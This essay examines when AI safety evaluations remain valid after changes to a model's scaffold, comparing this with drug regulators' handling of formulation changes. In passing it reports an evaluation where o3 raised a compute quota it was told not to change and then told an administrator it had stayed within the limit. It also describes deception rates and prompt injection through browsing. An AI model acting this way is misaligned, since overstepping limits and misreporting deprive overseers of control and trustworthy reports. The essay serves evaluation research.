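# When safety evaluations of an AI model still hold after its scaffolding changes

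## What a scaffold is and what a safety evaluation shows

Before an AI company releases a model, it usually runs safety evaluations, which test what the model can do, how it behaves and how well the protections around it work. A language model by itself only takes in text (and often images) and produces more text, so every test and every product also needs software that gives the model its task, runs any tools it calls and decides when to stop. This software, with its prompts and limits, is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. Scaffolds are far easier to change than models. Companies often change them after the evaluations without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training), and someone then has to decide whether the old results still apply.

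OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025 with web browsing among its tools. Yet the safety report released with it, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), reported factual error rates from runs in which o3 could not browse. These rates, which OpenAI calls hallucination rates, were 51% on SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short factual questions, and 33% on PersonQA, which asks about people. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported new rates for o3 of 4.6% and 2.4% on the same tests and attributed the improvement to browsing.

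Both pairs of numbers can be right, because they describe different systems. Someone who ruled o3 out for looking up facts after reading the April card would have misjudged the product with browsing. It would have been more dangerous to rely on the July card and then run o3 without a browsing tool. That mistake is easy to make, because many queries from developers' own software come without browsing, as OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes. Browsing also exposes a model to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and hopes that the model will obey them. A test without browsing cannot detect that danger.

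### The parts of a scaffold

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps, as a model coupled with a harness. The model proposes the next step, and the harness determines what information the model receives, what actions it can take, what the system stores and what happens after a failure. The survey divides the harness into six components, while *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) uses four, so the boundaries are partly a matter of preference. Five parts cover most of what people change.

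The system prompt is the text the model reads before anything from the user. It gives the model a role and rules, and it may tell it when to stop and ask for permission.

Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a search engine, a terminal or an email account, and permissions determine which calls go through. Scaffolds for the same kind of work differ greatly in the tools they provide. Among the coding agents in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Aider gives the model no tools, while SWE-agent gives it 35.

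Memory and context handling determine what the model can read at each step. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so over a long task the scaffold has to keep some of the history and may shorten or drop the rest. The coding agent mini-swe-agent passes on the full history, while OpenHands, another coding agent, condenses it. A condensed history takes less compute to process, but it can omit an instruction the user gave an hour earlier.

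Orchestration is the part of a scaffold that determines when each model call happens, what it sees and how the results are combined. It also determines who or what controls the loop, which *Inside the Scaffold* treats as arguably the most fundamental difference between designs. The user controls the loop in Aider, fixed code does in AutoCodeRover, and the model does in OpenHands.

Finally, budgets limit how many tokens (the small chunks of text in which models read and write) the system may use, how long it may run and how often it may retry. These limits matter for safety because a system allowed ten attempts at breaking into a server poses a different risk from a system allowed one.

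A configuration is a particular model in a particular scaffold, with its settings and safeguards. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) uses five components that can each be on or off (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection), which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and each further component doubles the count. No company will test them all, so a safety evaluation covers one configuration or a few, and the tested one becomes the reference configuration for judging every later change. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test suite for agents, avoids running models inside commercial product scaffolds, partly because these change between releases and nobody can then reproduce the old score.

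### Common designs

The simplest arrangement is a direct call, with a question going in and an answer coming out. Most of the scaffolds that researchers compare with it belong to a handful of families:

- A ReAct loop (the name joins "reasoning" and "acting") has the model write down a thought, choose an action such as a search, read the result and go round again until it decides that it has finished.
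- A planner-and-executor scaffold uses one call to write a plan and further calls to carry out the steps. Some versions report back to the planner so that it can revise.
- A critic or rater is an extra call that looks at the output of another. The critic returns comments for a second draft. The rater scores several drafts, and the scaffold keeps the best. Both roles can go to the same model under a different prompt.
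- Map-reduce delegation cuts a task into pieces, sends each piece to a separate worker call and has a last call merge the answers. A worker sees only what the cutting step passes on. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used a version for multiple-choice questions in which most workers never saw the answer options.

"Multi-agent" is a looser label for scaffolds in which several calls play different roles. Both Gringras and Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, use it for one of the designs they compare. Anyone relying on a result for "multi-agent scaffolds" should check what each agent in that study could see and do.

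### Three kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when someone makes it try, while a behavioural evaluation tests how often it acts unsafely when it could act safely. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, makes much the same distinction between a model's capabilities and its propensities.

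The o3 card has an example of each, both from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In one set of tests, the system prompt told o3 to sabotage another AI model. OpenAI explained that this measured how good o3 is at sabotage once it has that goal, not whether it would adopt the goal by itself. In another test, a model had 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the limit. Apollo had pushed the model hard to finish the task but had not asked it to cheat or lie, so this is evidence about behaviour.

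A safeguard test examines a protection outside the model's own behaviour, such as an input filter, a permission limit or a human approval step. ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user, launched with several of these protections. On sensitive sites, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user looked away. Its terminal could make only a few kinds of web request. OpenAI also switched off the agent's memory so that an attacker could not use a prompt injection to steal what was stored there. The agent's system card reports the model's trained resistance to injections separately, and warns that those results do not reflect the full set of protections. A model tested alone can therefore score quite differently from the product that uses it. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it expects fewer violations in real use than in its tests of the model alone.

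Safeguards and scaffolds are hard to separate in practice. When GPT-5.5 operates a computer, it asks the user to confirm risky actions. This resembles a human approval step, but it works only if the model asks. The policy on when to ask is in the system message, where developers can customise it, so an engineer who tidies up that prompt may change a safeguard without noticing.

### What each result lets one infer

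A finding that a model did something holds up better than any other kind when the scaffold changes. If a model has once planned a working attack on a network, its weights can do it under some scaffold, whatever scaffold comes later. A new scaffold might remove tools that the attack needed, which lowers the risk from that product, but anyone who can still reach the model may be able to restore them. The evaluator does have to be clear about what the model did. The ChatGPT agent card points out that a model with a browser can score well on a reasoning test by finding answers online instead of reasoning.

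"It could not do this" is much weaker, because it depends on elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give through prompts, tools and effort. Starace complains that published agent scores mix up what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. A failed attempt is ambiguous in the same way, since the model may lack the ability or may just have lacked the right tool or enough tries.

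Running more trials can be enough to overturn such a finding. OpenAI tests models on a cyber range, a set of simulated networks to break into. In its original tests there, ChatGPT agent failed an exercise called Simple Privilege Escalation in all 16 tries. When OpenAI ran it 30 times for the GPT-5 card, it succeeded once, and OpenAI attributed the higher score to the larger number of trials. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If the agent's true chance of success were 1 in 30 on each independent try, the chance of 16 straight failures would be (29/30)¹⁶, or about 58%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 16 failures in 16 tries are compatible with a success rate as high as 17%.

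Help with the task also affects results. GPT-5's main reasoning model solved none of the range exercises unaided, but when OpenAI gave it a rough plan, it occasionally solved two of the easier ones. A planner-and-executor scaffold also supplies a plan, so it might recover some of that gain, though the model has to write the plan itself. OpenAI's system cards describe capability results as a lower bound that other scaffolding could exceed.

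A rate such as "it misbehaved in 2% of runs" applies to one configuration and one mix of tasks. Apollo found that GPT-5's reasoning model acted deceptively in about 4% of runs on tasks designed to bring deception out. OpenAI's own monitor flagged about 2.1% of the model's responses in conversations representative of ordinary use. The two figures count different things in different situations, so neither is GPT-5's overall deception rate. The corresponding figures for o3 were 8% and 4.8%, so the newer model's rate was roughly half the older one's both times. That's only one pair of models, but it suggests that a ranking can stay the same when a change of conditions alters the rates.

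*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that such rates carry over from a bare model to an agent, and argues that safety researchers rely on it without much support. It notes, for instance, that a model inside a scaffold receives much larger and more complex inputs than a model answering test questions. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and the question as open.

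A safeguard's test result applies to the part of the system where it was tested. If a filter caught 99 of 100 malicious web pages, that is evidence about text that passes through the filter. If an email tool is then added and its contents reach the model by another route, the filter may work exactly as before but protect the model less. Changing a setting can also weaken protection. ChatGPT agent launched without memory, and OpenAI said at the time that it might revisit that decision. Turning memory on would remove a protection without changing the model's weights.

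### When an evaluation still holds

An evaluation still holds after a scaffold change if it would still justify the decision that rested on it. Requiring the same results would be too strict, since nearly any scaffold change alters some score. For example, ChatGPT agent's single success on the cyber range overturned the finding that it could not do the exercise. That success would hardly have overturned a judgement about serious cyber risk, since OpenAI judged that even GPT-5's smaller reasoning model, which solved the exercise twice, fell short of that level of risk.

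A decision can withstand more change when it has more headroom, which is the distance between the measured result and the threshold at which the decision would change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do autonomously, stated its headroom for GPT-5. It thought it unlikely that the model would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or could survive and spread on its own, and it expected those conclusions to hold after a further improvement about as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. Its stated assumptions included OpenAI's assertion that it knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance. A scaffold that did so would undermine the conclusions even if the model's weights stayed the same.

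OpenAI has used headroom to decide what to retest. The "pro" version of GPT-5 is the same model with a setting that uses extra computing power for parallel work. OpenAI treated the ordinary version's safety results as "strong proxies" for the pro version's and mostly did not repeat the tests. It made an exception for biology, because parallel computing can raise some scores and the model was already near the company's "High" threshold there.

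In the forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected to this policy because GPT-5.4 Pro had come out with no published safety evaluations of its own, although it was probably the best system available for some dangerous kinds of work. One commenter suggested that OpenAI's reasoning was that if tests show a model is safe even in malicious hands, anything that is merely scaffolding on top of it must be safe too. Another replied that evaluations should measure the system. The first commenter's argument holds if the tests drew out at least as much capability as the new scaffold will, or if the results left enough headroom to cover the shortfall. OpenAI can't assume that the first condition is met, because it describes its own results as a lower bound. By April 2026, OpenAI said that for GPT-5.5 Pro it generally relied on the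 base model's results and ran separate tests where the setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed.

### The comparison with drugs

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. A clinical trial tests a particular tablet, made by a particular process from an active ingredient, fillers, binders and perhaps a coating. Later the manufacturer may want to use a cheaper filler or a different factory, and the regulator must decide whether the old trial still supports selling the new tablet. The active ingredient corresponds to the model, and the other ingredients and the process correspond to the scaffold. How far this comparison holds must be tested against the evidence, and there is an obvious reason for doubt. Fillers are not supposed to have effects of their own. When a new one matters, it is often because it changes how much of the drug reaches the blood and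 how fast, which a laboratory can measure. A new scaffold can give the model a browser or turn one call into forty, and AI evaluators so far have no equivalent measurement for such changes.

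## How drug regulators decide when a changed product needs new evidence

In 1968 and 1969, people with epilepsy in Australia began to show signs of poisoning by phenytoin, the medicine that controlled their seizures, although their capsules contained the same amount of the drug as before. In *Outbreak of anticonvulsant intoxication in an Australian city*, Tyrer, Eadie and colleagues (1970) found that all the affected patients they studied in Brisbane took the same brand. In 87% of them, the blood level of phenytoin was above the therapeutic range, the range in which a drug works without poisoning the patient. Lowering the dose relieved the symptoms in every case. Several months before the outbreak, the manufacturer had changed the capsules' excipient (any ingredient other than the drug itself), and the doctors concluded that this was probably the cause.

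The old excipient was calcium sulphate, a filler that bulks out a small dose, and the new one was lactose. Later work by the same Brisbane group, reviewed in *Are Excipients Inert?* (Silva, Davies and Löbenberg, 2018), showed that patients absorbed much less phenytoin from the calcium sulphate capsules and passed some of it in their faeces. The calcium sulphate had been reducing absorption, and patients had settled on doses that suited a capsule delivering less than its label suggested. When lactose replaced it, the same doses were too high.

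Phenytoin is unusually sensitive to this sort of change. Its therapeutic range is only 10 to 20 micrograms per millilitre, and the body clears it by a process that saturates. *Bioavailability of phenytoin* (1979) explains that even small changes in absorption can therefore cause major changes in the blood level. If a patient absorbs R milligrams a day, the standard equation for a saturating process gives a steady blood level of K × R / (V − R), where V is the most the body can clear in a day and K is the blood level at which it clears half that much. Plausible round numbers for an adult are 500 milligrams for V and 5 micrograms per millilitre for K. With these values, a patient who absorbs 350 milligrams a day settles at about 12 micrograms per millilitre, near the bottom of the range. If a new filler raises absorption by a fifth, to 420 milligrams, the level settles at about 26, well above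 the range.

Researchers still disagree about the chemistry. The Brisbane group reported in 1972 that almost a quarter of the phenytoin in the calcium sulphate capsules had become less soluble before patients took them, and suspected that it had formed a calcium salt. Silva and colleagues saw no reaction over at least three days when they mixed the dry powders, but they did see one after adding water. They suggest that the capsules may have absorbed moisture and carbon dioxide from the air. They also found that lactose, the replacement, reacts with phenytoin sodium in water, although they know of no patient whose treatment failed because of it. The date of the change is also uncertain. Silva and colleagues place it in the early 1960s, while the Brisbane doctors, who were treating the patients at the time, place it a few months before the outbreak.

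Silva and colleagues filled capsules with phenytoin and each of the two fillers and measured how fast the drug dissolved in water. On the usual scale, a score of 50 or more means that two products dissolve similarly, and this pair scored 52. The change that poisoned people in Brisbane might therefore have passed a dissolution test. This is uncertain because the tested capsules were freshly made in a laboratory half a century later, and the trouble with the originals may have developed in storage.

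Regulators now treat phenytoin cautiously. In July 2018 Pfizer announced a small change to the capsules it sold in New Zealand, adding lactose to one strength and using a ready-made mix of sugar and starch in both. *Phenytoin (Dilantin) capsules formulation change* (2019), from New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe, reports that a study had shown the new capsules to be bioequivalent to the old, meaning they deliver the drug into the blood at much the same rate and to much the same extent. Pfizer still advised doctors to measure patients' blood levels seven to ten days after the switch. By April 2019, seizures had been reported in three of the few thousand patients on these capsules. All three had low phenytoin levels and had previously gone a long time without a seizure.

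Three reports do not prove that the new capsules were to blame. But bioequivalence is a finding about averages. *Blood Phenytoin Concentrations Produced by Ingestion of Three Different Phenytoin Preparations*, by Appleton, Eadie and colleagues, had already reported that three brands were equivalent in general but not for every patient.

### Eprex and the rubber stoppers

The other case involves a protein, and the problem was harder to detect. Epoetin is a manufactured version of erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts bone marrow to make red blood cells. Doctors give it to people with kidney disease, who often produce too little of the hormone. In epoetin's first decade on the market, doctors reported three patients taking it who developed pure red cell aplasia, a disorder in which the marrow almost stops making red cells.

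In 1998 the maker of Eprex, a Johnson & Johnson brand of epoetin alfa sold outside the United States, changed the stabiliser that keeps the protein intact. It replaced human albumin with polysorbate 80, a detergent, to remove a hypothetical risk of infection from the albumin. The number of patients producing antibodies against the drug then began to rise. These antibodies also neutralised whatever erythropoietin the patients' own bodies still made.

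The company checked the manufacturing process and the finished product and found nothing irregular. But according to Boven, Stryker and colleagues (2005), in *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation*, an experimental chromatography test, which separates a liquid into its components, showed a series of small extra peaks. The peaks came from organic compounds that the polysorbate had apparently drawn out of the rubber stoppers in the prefilled syringes. In mice, the same compounds strengthened the immune response to a different protein.

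The stoppers were not new. Eprex syringes had used them since 1994 without trouble. Boven and colleagues counted the cases among kidney patients who injected the drug under the skin, from 1989 to April 2004:

| Form of Eprex | Cases | Patient-years of use | Cases per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysorbate, syringe with uncoated stopper | 182 | 530,991 | 3.43 |
| Polysorbate, syringe with coated stopper | 1 | 43,659 | 0.23 |
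| Polysorbate, vial | 1 | 71,630 | 0.14 |
| Albumin, all forms | 10 | 598,690 | 0.17 |

If the stopper explanation is right, the harm came from combining polysorbate with uncoated stoppers, since uncoated stoppers did little harm when the stabiliser was albumin and polysorbate did little harm with coated stoppers. Testing the new stabiliser in a vial would have missed the problem. Scaffold parts can also interact, for instance when a new browsing tool feeds untrusted text into a memory feature that was safe when only the user could write to it.

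The evidence for this explanation is good but has gaps. In 2001 to 2003, when both kinds of syringe were on the market, the rate was 4.61 per 10,000 patient-years in the uncoated group and 0.26 in the coated group, a ratio of 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3 to 707, because the coated group had only one case. The researchers also had to estimate how many people used each form, and several of them worked for Johnson & Johnson.

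A rival explanation is that the polysorbate formula made the protein less stable, especially in heat, so that it lost its shape or clumped and provoked the immune system. Later medical papers, including *Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents in the Management of Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease* and *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)*, still give both explanations. The low rates with coated stoppers and with vials are evidence against instability being the only cause, since those products also contained polysorbate.

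The way the outbreak ended does not show what caused it, because several things changed at once. Bennett, Luminari and colleagues (2004), in *Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy*, report that the rate fell by 83% after new procedures for storing, handling and giving the drug. Better refrigeration would both protect an unstable protein and slow the leaching, which Boven and colleagues found to increase with heat. Over the same period, many patients switched to injections into a vein, a route with no recorded cases, and coated stoppers gradually replaced the uncoated ones.

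An ordinary clinical trial would probably have missed the problem. At a rate of 4.61 cases per 10,000 patient-years, a trial that followed 1,000 patients for a year would have had about a 63% chance of recording no cases. The company would have needed roughly 6,500 patient-years for a 95% chance of recording at least one. Harms this rare can usually be found only by surveillance after the change, which is how Eprex's maker found this one.

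### Three levels of change

A regulator cannot require 6,500 patient-years of evidence each time a manufacturer replaces a mixer, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed a way to concentrate testing on the changes most likely to matter. It published one for ordinary tablets and capsules in *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (1995), which drug makers call SUPAC-IR, from "scale-up and postapproval changes" and "immediate release". The guidance does not bind the FDA or anyone else. It covers changes to the ingredients, the manufacturing site, the batch size, and the equipment and process, but not changes to the amount of the drug itself.

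SUPAC-IR sorts changes into levels. For ingredients, a Level 1 change is unlikely to have any detectable impact on the product's quality and performance. A Level 2 change could have a significant impact, and a Level 3 change is likely to. These definitions would be of little use if every company applied them by its own judgement, so the guidance turns them into numbers. Each excipient has a limit, stated as a percentage of the tablet's total weight:

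| Excipient and its job | Level 1, up to | Level 2, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Filler (adds bulk) | 5% | 10% |
| Disintegrant (breaks the tablet up): starch | 3% | 6% |
| Disintegrant: other | 1% | 2% |
| Binder (holds the tablet together) | 0.5% | 1% |
| Lubricant (stops sticking): calcium or magnesium stearate | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Lubricant: other | 1% | 2% |
| Glidant (helps powder flow): talc | 1% | 2% |
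| Glidant: other | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Film coat | 1% | 2% |

A company can change the amount of filler in a 500-milligram tablet by up to 25 milligrams and stay within Level 1, but it can change the amount of magnesium stearate by only 1.25 milligrams. The limit for magnesium stearate is much tighter because it repels water, and a little too much can make the tablet dissolve more slowly.

Together, all the excipient changes may also total no more than 5% of the tablet's weight at Level 1 and 10% at Level 2. Increases and decreases both count toward this limit. In the FDA's example, a company that adds 2.5% lactose and removes 2.5% cellulose has reached the 5% limit for Level 1. The company has to measure changes from the approved recipe, not from its latest revision.

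Adding or removing an excipient is a Level 3 change whatever the amount, unless the company is only removing a colour or flavour or switching to another approved printing ink. Under these rules, replacing calcium sulphate with lactose in phenytoin capsules would have been a Level 3 change.

AI developers could copy the idea of levels more easily than the numbers. Decades of experience with tablets make a 5% change in filler meaningful. A 5% cut to a system prompt has no such established meaning, because it could remove a greeting or the instruction to ask before sending money. The rule about additions carries over better because it considers the kind of change before the amount.

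### Reporting a change and testing it

For each change, SUPAC-IR specifies separately what the company must test and when it must tell the FDA. The company can report a change in three ways. It can describe the change in its next annual report. It can file a "changes being effected" supplement and start selling the changed product without waiting for approval, though the FDA may later reject the change. Or it can file a prior approval supplement and wait for the FDA's decision.

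| Change | Main comparison in the laboratory | Study in people | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients, Level 1 | Usual release tests | No | Annual report |
| Ingredients, Level 2 | Dissolution test suited to the drug | No | Prior approval |
| Ingredients, Level 3 | Dissolution profile | Yes | Prior approval |
| Site: same facility | Usual release tests | No | Annual report |
| Site: same campus or next block | Usual release tests | No | Changes being effected |
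| Site: different campus | Dissolution profile | No | Changes being effected |
| Batch up to 10 times the test batch | Usual release tests | No | Annual report |
| Batch more than 10 times | Dissolution profile | No | Changes being effected |
| Equipment of the same design | Usual release tests | No | Annual report |
| Equipment of a different design and principle | Dissolution profiles in five liquids | No | Prior approval |
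| Process settings within the validated range | Usual release tests | No | Annual report |
| Process settings outside that range | Dissolution profile | No | Changes being effected |
| New type of process | Dissolution profile | Yes | Prior approval |

Most of these changes also require stability testing, in which the company stores a batch and checks that it does not deteriorate. The company may have to test three batches instead of one if the product is too new to have much of a record. "Usual release tests" are the checks every batch must pass before leaving the factory. A dissolution profile shows how much of the drug has dissolved at several times, typically from 15 minutes to two hours, and the company compares the changed product's profile with that of the current one.

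The FDA's filing requirements for a change often differ in strictness from its testing requirements. A Level 2 change of ingredients needs the FDA's approval in advance, but no human study if the product passes its dissolution test. Moving production to the next block requires a supplement, even though the tablets need no new dissolution test. Switching from wet granulation, which binds the powder with liquid, to pressing the powder dry requires prior approval and normally a human study.

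Prior approval lets an outsider disagree with how the company classified a change before patients take the product. That can be worth having even when the tests are inexpensive. An AI developer who decides that a scaffold change needs no new evaluation often also decides that nobody outside needs to hear about it. Under SUPAC-IR, by contrast, even the smallest change of ingredients goes into a report that the FDA can read.

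In the human study, each volunteer takes the old product once and the new product once, in random order, with enough time between them for the first dose to clear. Researchers take blood samples after each dose and compare how much of the drug reached the blood and how fast. They do not test again whether the drug works, because the original trials already showed what a given amount in the blood does. The study only has to show that the changed tablet delivers that amount. A company can skip the human study if it has verified that its laboratory results predict blood levels for this product.

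This shortcut makes the whole scheme affordable, and it works only if the drug's blood level accounts for nearly all of a tablet's effect. Drug makers justified it with a long record of measurements. SUPAC-IR gives little guidance on combined changes. Its site rules, for instance, assume that the equipment, procedures and controls stay the same, and a company that makes several changes at once or in quick succession has to ask the FDA what to do. Scaffold updates usually change several things together, so a set of rules for scaffolds would often have to cover combined changes.

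### Stricter rules for sensitive drugs

The same change can be minor for one drug and major for another. SUPAC-IR lists 25 drugs or drug combinations with a narrow therapeutic range, including phenytoin, lithium and the blood thinner warfarin. For these drugs, changes in excipient amounts have no Level 2, so any change beyond the Level 1 limits is a Level 3 change and the company needs a study in people.

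A patient with a phenytoin level of 18 is near the top of the therapeutic range. A 10% change in filler may affect a phenytoin capsule no more than any other capsule, but even a small increase in absorption can push this patient above the range. The FDA therefore applies stricter rules when an error would do more harm, even if the error is no more likely.

The guidance also looks at how easily the drug gets from the tablet into the blood, which involves two steps. It has to dissolve, and then it has to cross the wall of the gut. The FDA counts a drug as highly soluble if the largest dose dissolves in 250 millilitres of liquid, about a glass of water, at any acidity found in the gut. A 400-milligram tablet of a drug that dissolves at only 1 milligram per millilitre would need 400 millilitres, so that drug has low solubility. High permeability generally means that the body absorbs more than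 90% of it. The tests for a Level 2 change of ingredients follow from these two properties:

- A drug that dissolves well and crosses the gut wall well needs one simple test, in which 85% must dissolve in acid within 15 minutes. Such a drug reaches the blood much as it would from a drink, and the filler has little chance to interfere. If the product fails, the company moves on to a fuller comparison.
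- A drug that dissolves well but crosses poorly needs a dissolution profile at several times, which should be similar to that of the current product.
- A drug that dissolves poorly but crosses well needs profiles in five liquids of different acidity, since dissolving is the slow step and the excipients can speed it up or hold it back.
- A drug that does both poorly gets no Level 2 allowance for changed amounts. Beyond the Level 1 limits it needs a human study.

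Laboratory tests are a poor guide to how drugs that dissolve and absorb badly will behave in the body. Regulators therefore require more human evidence for these drugs, even when they are harmless. An AI evaluator could similarly ask how close the old result was to the threshold and whether a quick test of the changed scaffold would reveal the effect that matters.

### The legal categories and established conditions

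SUPAC-IR is based on section 314.70 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which covers changes to approved drugs in general. The regulation sorts changes by their potential to harm the product's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. If that potential is substantial, the company needs FDA approval before shipping the changed product. If it is moderate, the company files a supplement and can ship the changed product 30 days after the FDA receives it, or immediately for certain changes. If it is minimal, the company describes the change in its annual report.

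The European Union calls such changes variations and sorts them into similar tiers. For a Type IA variation, the company makes the change and tells the regulator afterwards. For Type IB, it notifies the regulator first and can normally go ahead if it hears no objection within 30 days. A Type II variation needs approval. The EU kept these types when it revised its variation rules in 2024. A change that fits none of the listed categories generally counts as Type IB, so a company can't treat a change as trivial just because the rules didn't foresee it. This default would be useful for scaffolds too, because engineers keep inventing parts that aren't on any list.

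An older problem in both systems is that an application to sell a drug runs to thousands of pages, and it is not always clear which details the company has promised to keep. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and companies agree on common technical standards, addressed this in its 2019 guideline, ICH Q12. The guideline introduces "established conditions", which are the details that a regulator and a company treat as legally binding because the product's quality depends on them. If the company changes one, it must report the change or ask for approval, depending on the risk. Everything else in the application is supporting information, which the company can change under its own quality system, where inspectors may check the records.

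In a step that mixes powders, for example, the way the mixer works and the permitted range of mixing times might be established conditions, while the mixer's manufacturer might not be. A company that can show it understands its process well may justify a shorter list of established conditions or looser reporting for some of them. Q12 also lets a company and a regulator agree in advance on a plan for handling a future change.

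Established conditions matter for AI because defining them requires someone to write down, before any change, what the evidence depends on. For GPT-5.5, the list would surely include the system message's policy on when the model asks for confirmation. An engineer tidying up that prompt would then know that changing the policy required a review.

### When the product is too complex to measure fully

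Most tablets contain a small molecule that chemists can identify exactly. Proteins such as epoetin are much larger, come out of living cells as a mixture of slightly different forms, and can change shape without changing their composition, so no set of tests describes them completely. ICH Q5E, the guideline for such products, took effect in Europe in June 2005 as the European Medicines Agency's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005). It is a closer model for AI than SUPAC-IR because it does not use a single measurement as a proxy for safety. It also has no table of percentages, and manufacturers must choose the tests themselves and justify their choice.

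Q5E asks whether the product is comparable before and after the change. Comparable does not mean identical. The two versions must be "highly similar", and the manufacturer must know enough about the product to be sure that any remaining differences will not harm its safety or its effect. The manufacturer should set the criteria for "highly similar" before it compares the results. The comparison can then end in one of five ways:

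1. The versions are highly similar and the manufacturer foresees no harm. They are comparable.
2. The versions look highly similar, but the tests could not have detected some differences that matter. The manufacturer should consider further laboratory tests, or studies in animals or people.
3. The tests show some differences, but the manufacturer can justify from its experience and data that they will do no harm. The versions are comparable.
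4. The tests show some differences and the manufacturer cannot rule out harm. More laboratory data are unlikely to settle the question, so it should consider studies in animals or people.
5. The differences are so large that the versions are not highly similar. They are not comparable, and the guideline does not deal with them further.

A difference in test results, or the lack of one, does not by itself settle whether a change is acceptable. Eprex with its new stabiliser fell under outcome 2 before anyone ran the experimental chromatography, because it looked fine on tests that could not detect the problem. Finding the extra peaks moved it to outcome 4, because nobody could tell from the chemistry alone whether the compounds would harm patients. An AI system that has gained a browser also falls under outcome 2 if its only prompt injection tests ran without one.

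When laboratory evidence is not enough, the manufacturer may run what Q5E calls a comparability bridging study, which provides just enough animal or human data for the existing results to apply to the changed product. The amount needed depends on the product. Q5E tells manufacturers to consider how well they understand the way the drug works, how wide its therapeutic range is, who takes it and for how long. It notes that injection under the skin might provoke an immune reaction more often than injection into a vein, a pattern doctors had seen with Eprex. It also suggests considering each group of patients separately, since a difference that is harmless in one may matter in another.

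Q5E warns that the release tests manufacturers already run are generally not adequate on their own to judge a change. Manufacturers choose these tests to confirm that each batch has the usual quality, not to describe the product in full. If a new process introduces a new impurity, a test designed around the old impurities may miss it. Q5E also treats a result that is within the accepted limits but outside the product's usual pattern as a possible sign of a real difference. Manufacturers should not normally widen the limits to accommodate an awkward result.

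Software teams run short automatic release tests before each update. These tests will catch a scaffold that crashes or a model that has stopped refusing an obviously harmful request. But they were written for the old scaffold, so a team that has just enabled agents to message each other probably has no test for what the agents might say.

Q5E recommends measuring the same property by methods that work on different principles, so that one method may catch what another misses. It also recommends tests over time, because a trace of an enzyme that slowly breaks down the protein may go undetected until the product has been stored for months. When a change affects one step, the manufacturer may be able to limit its checks to that step, but only if there is no sign that the later steps or their products are affected. A change that affects several steps calls for a wider analysis.

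According to a footnote in Q5E, two versions of a product may not be comparable if the new one is improved enough to suggest a significant benefit in safety or effect. The regulator may still accept the new version, and the guideline advises the manufacturer to consult the regulator. The phenytoin capsules show why an improvement can be dangerous. The lactose capsule delivered the drug better, and it poisoned people because their doses were based on the worse capsule. A better scaffold can similarly make a capability evaluation unreliable. If the company concluded that a model was safe because it failed at a dangerous task, an upgrade that helps the model succeed at ordinary work is a reason to run that test again.

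## How far a new scaffold moves measured capability

In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a score of 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The model ran in CORE-Agent, a scaffold from the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The same model scored 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with a plain ReAct loop, also using Opus 4.5, and found no significant gain from Claude Code.

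The leaderboard team's post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that the new scaffold raised the model's score from 42% to 78%. The final score was 95%, but the last 17 percentage points came from corrected grading. The team found that it had wrongly failed the model on eight tasks, and it dropped a ninth because a dataset had gone offline.

METR measured the model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that it completes half the time. METR repeatedly resampled its results to gauge the uncertainty, and Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, which is about chance. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. Codex beat METR's own Triframe scaffold, which proposes several actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest, in only 14.5% of samples. Concerned that Claude Code had run short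 of tokens, METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the estimate barely changed. METR describes its adapters for the two commercial scaffolds as rough and thinks that small changes to them could help moderately.

The results most likely differ because Claude Code was compared with a different scaffold in each case. METR's loop apparently let Opus 4.5 perform about as well as it could, while CORE-Agent held it back. The leaderboard team suspects that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered Opus 4.5. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code. The gain from a new scaffold therefore depends on how poorly the old one suited the model, and an evaluator can't predict the gain without knowing how poor that fit was.

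Researchers have known for years that scaffolds can matter. Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers could improve AI systems significantly without expensive retraining. Guo and colleagues recount that SWE-agent then showed a redesigned interface could substantially raise a fixed model's coding score. In a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues, cited by Starace, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a coding benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. The 2026 studies matter more because they test models that depend less on scaffolding.

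### How much a score moves by itself

Agent scores also vary between identical runs because a model's choices are partly random. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used this variation as a baseline. They ran seven models in three coding scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, then reran many of the same configurations.

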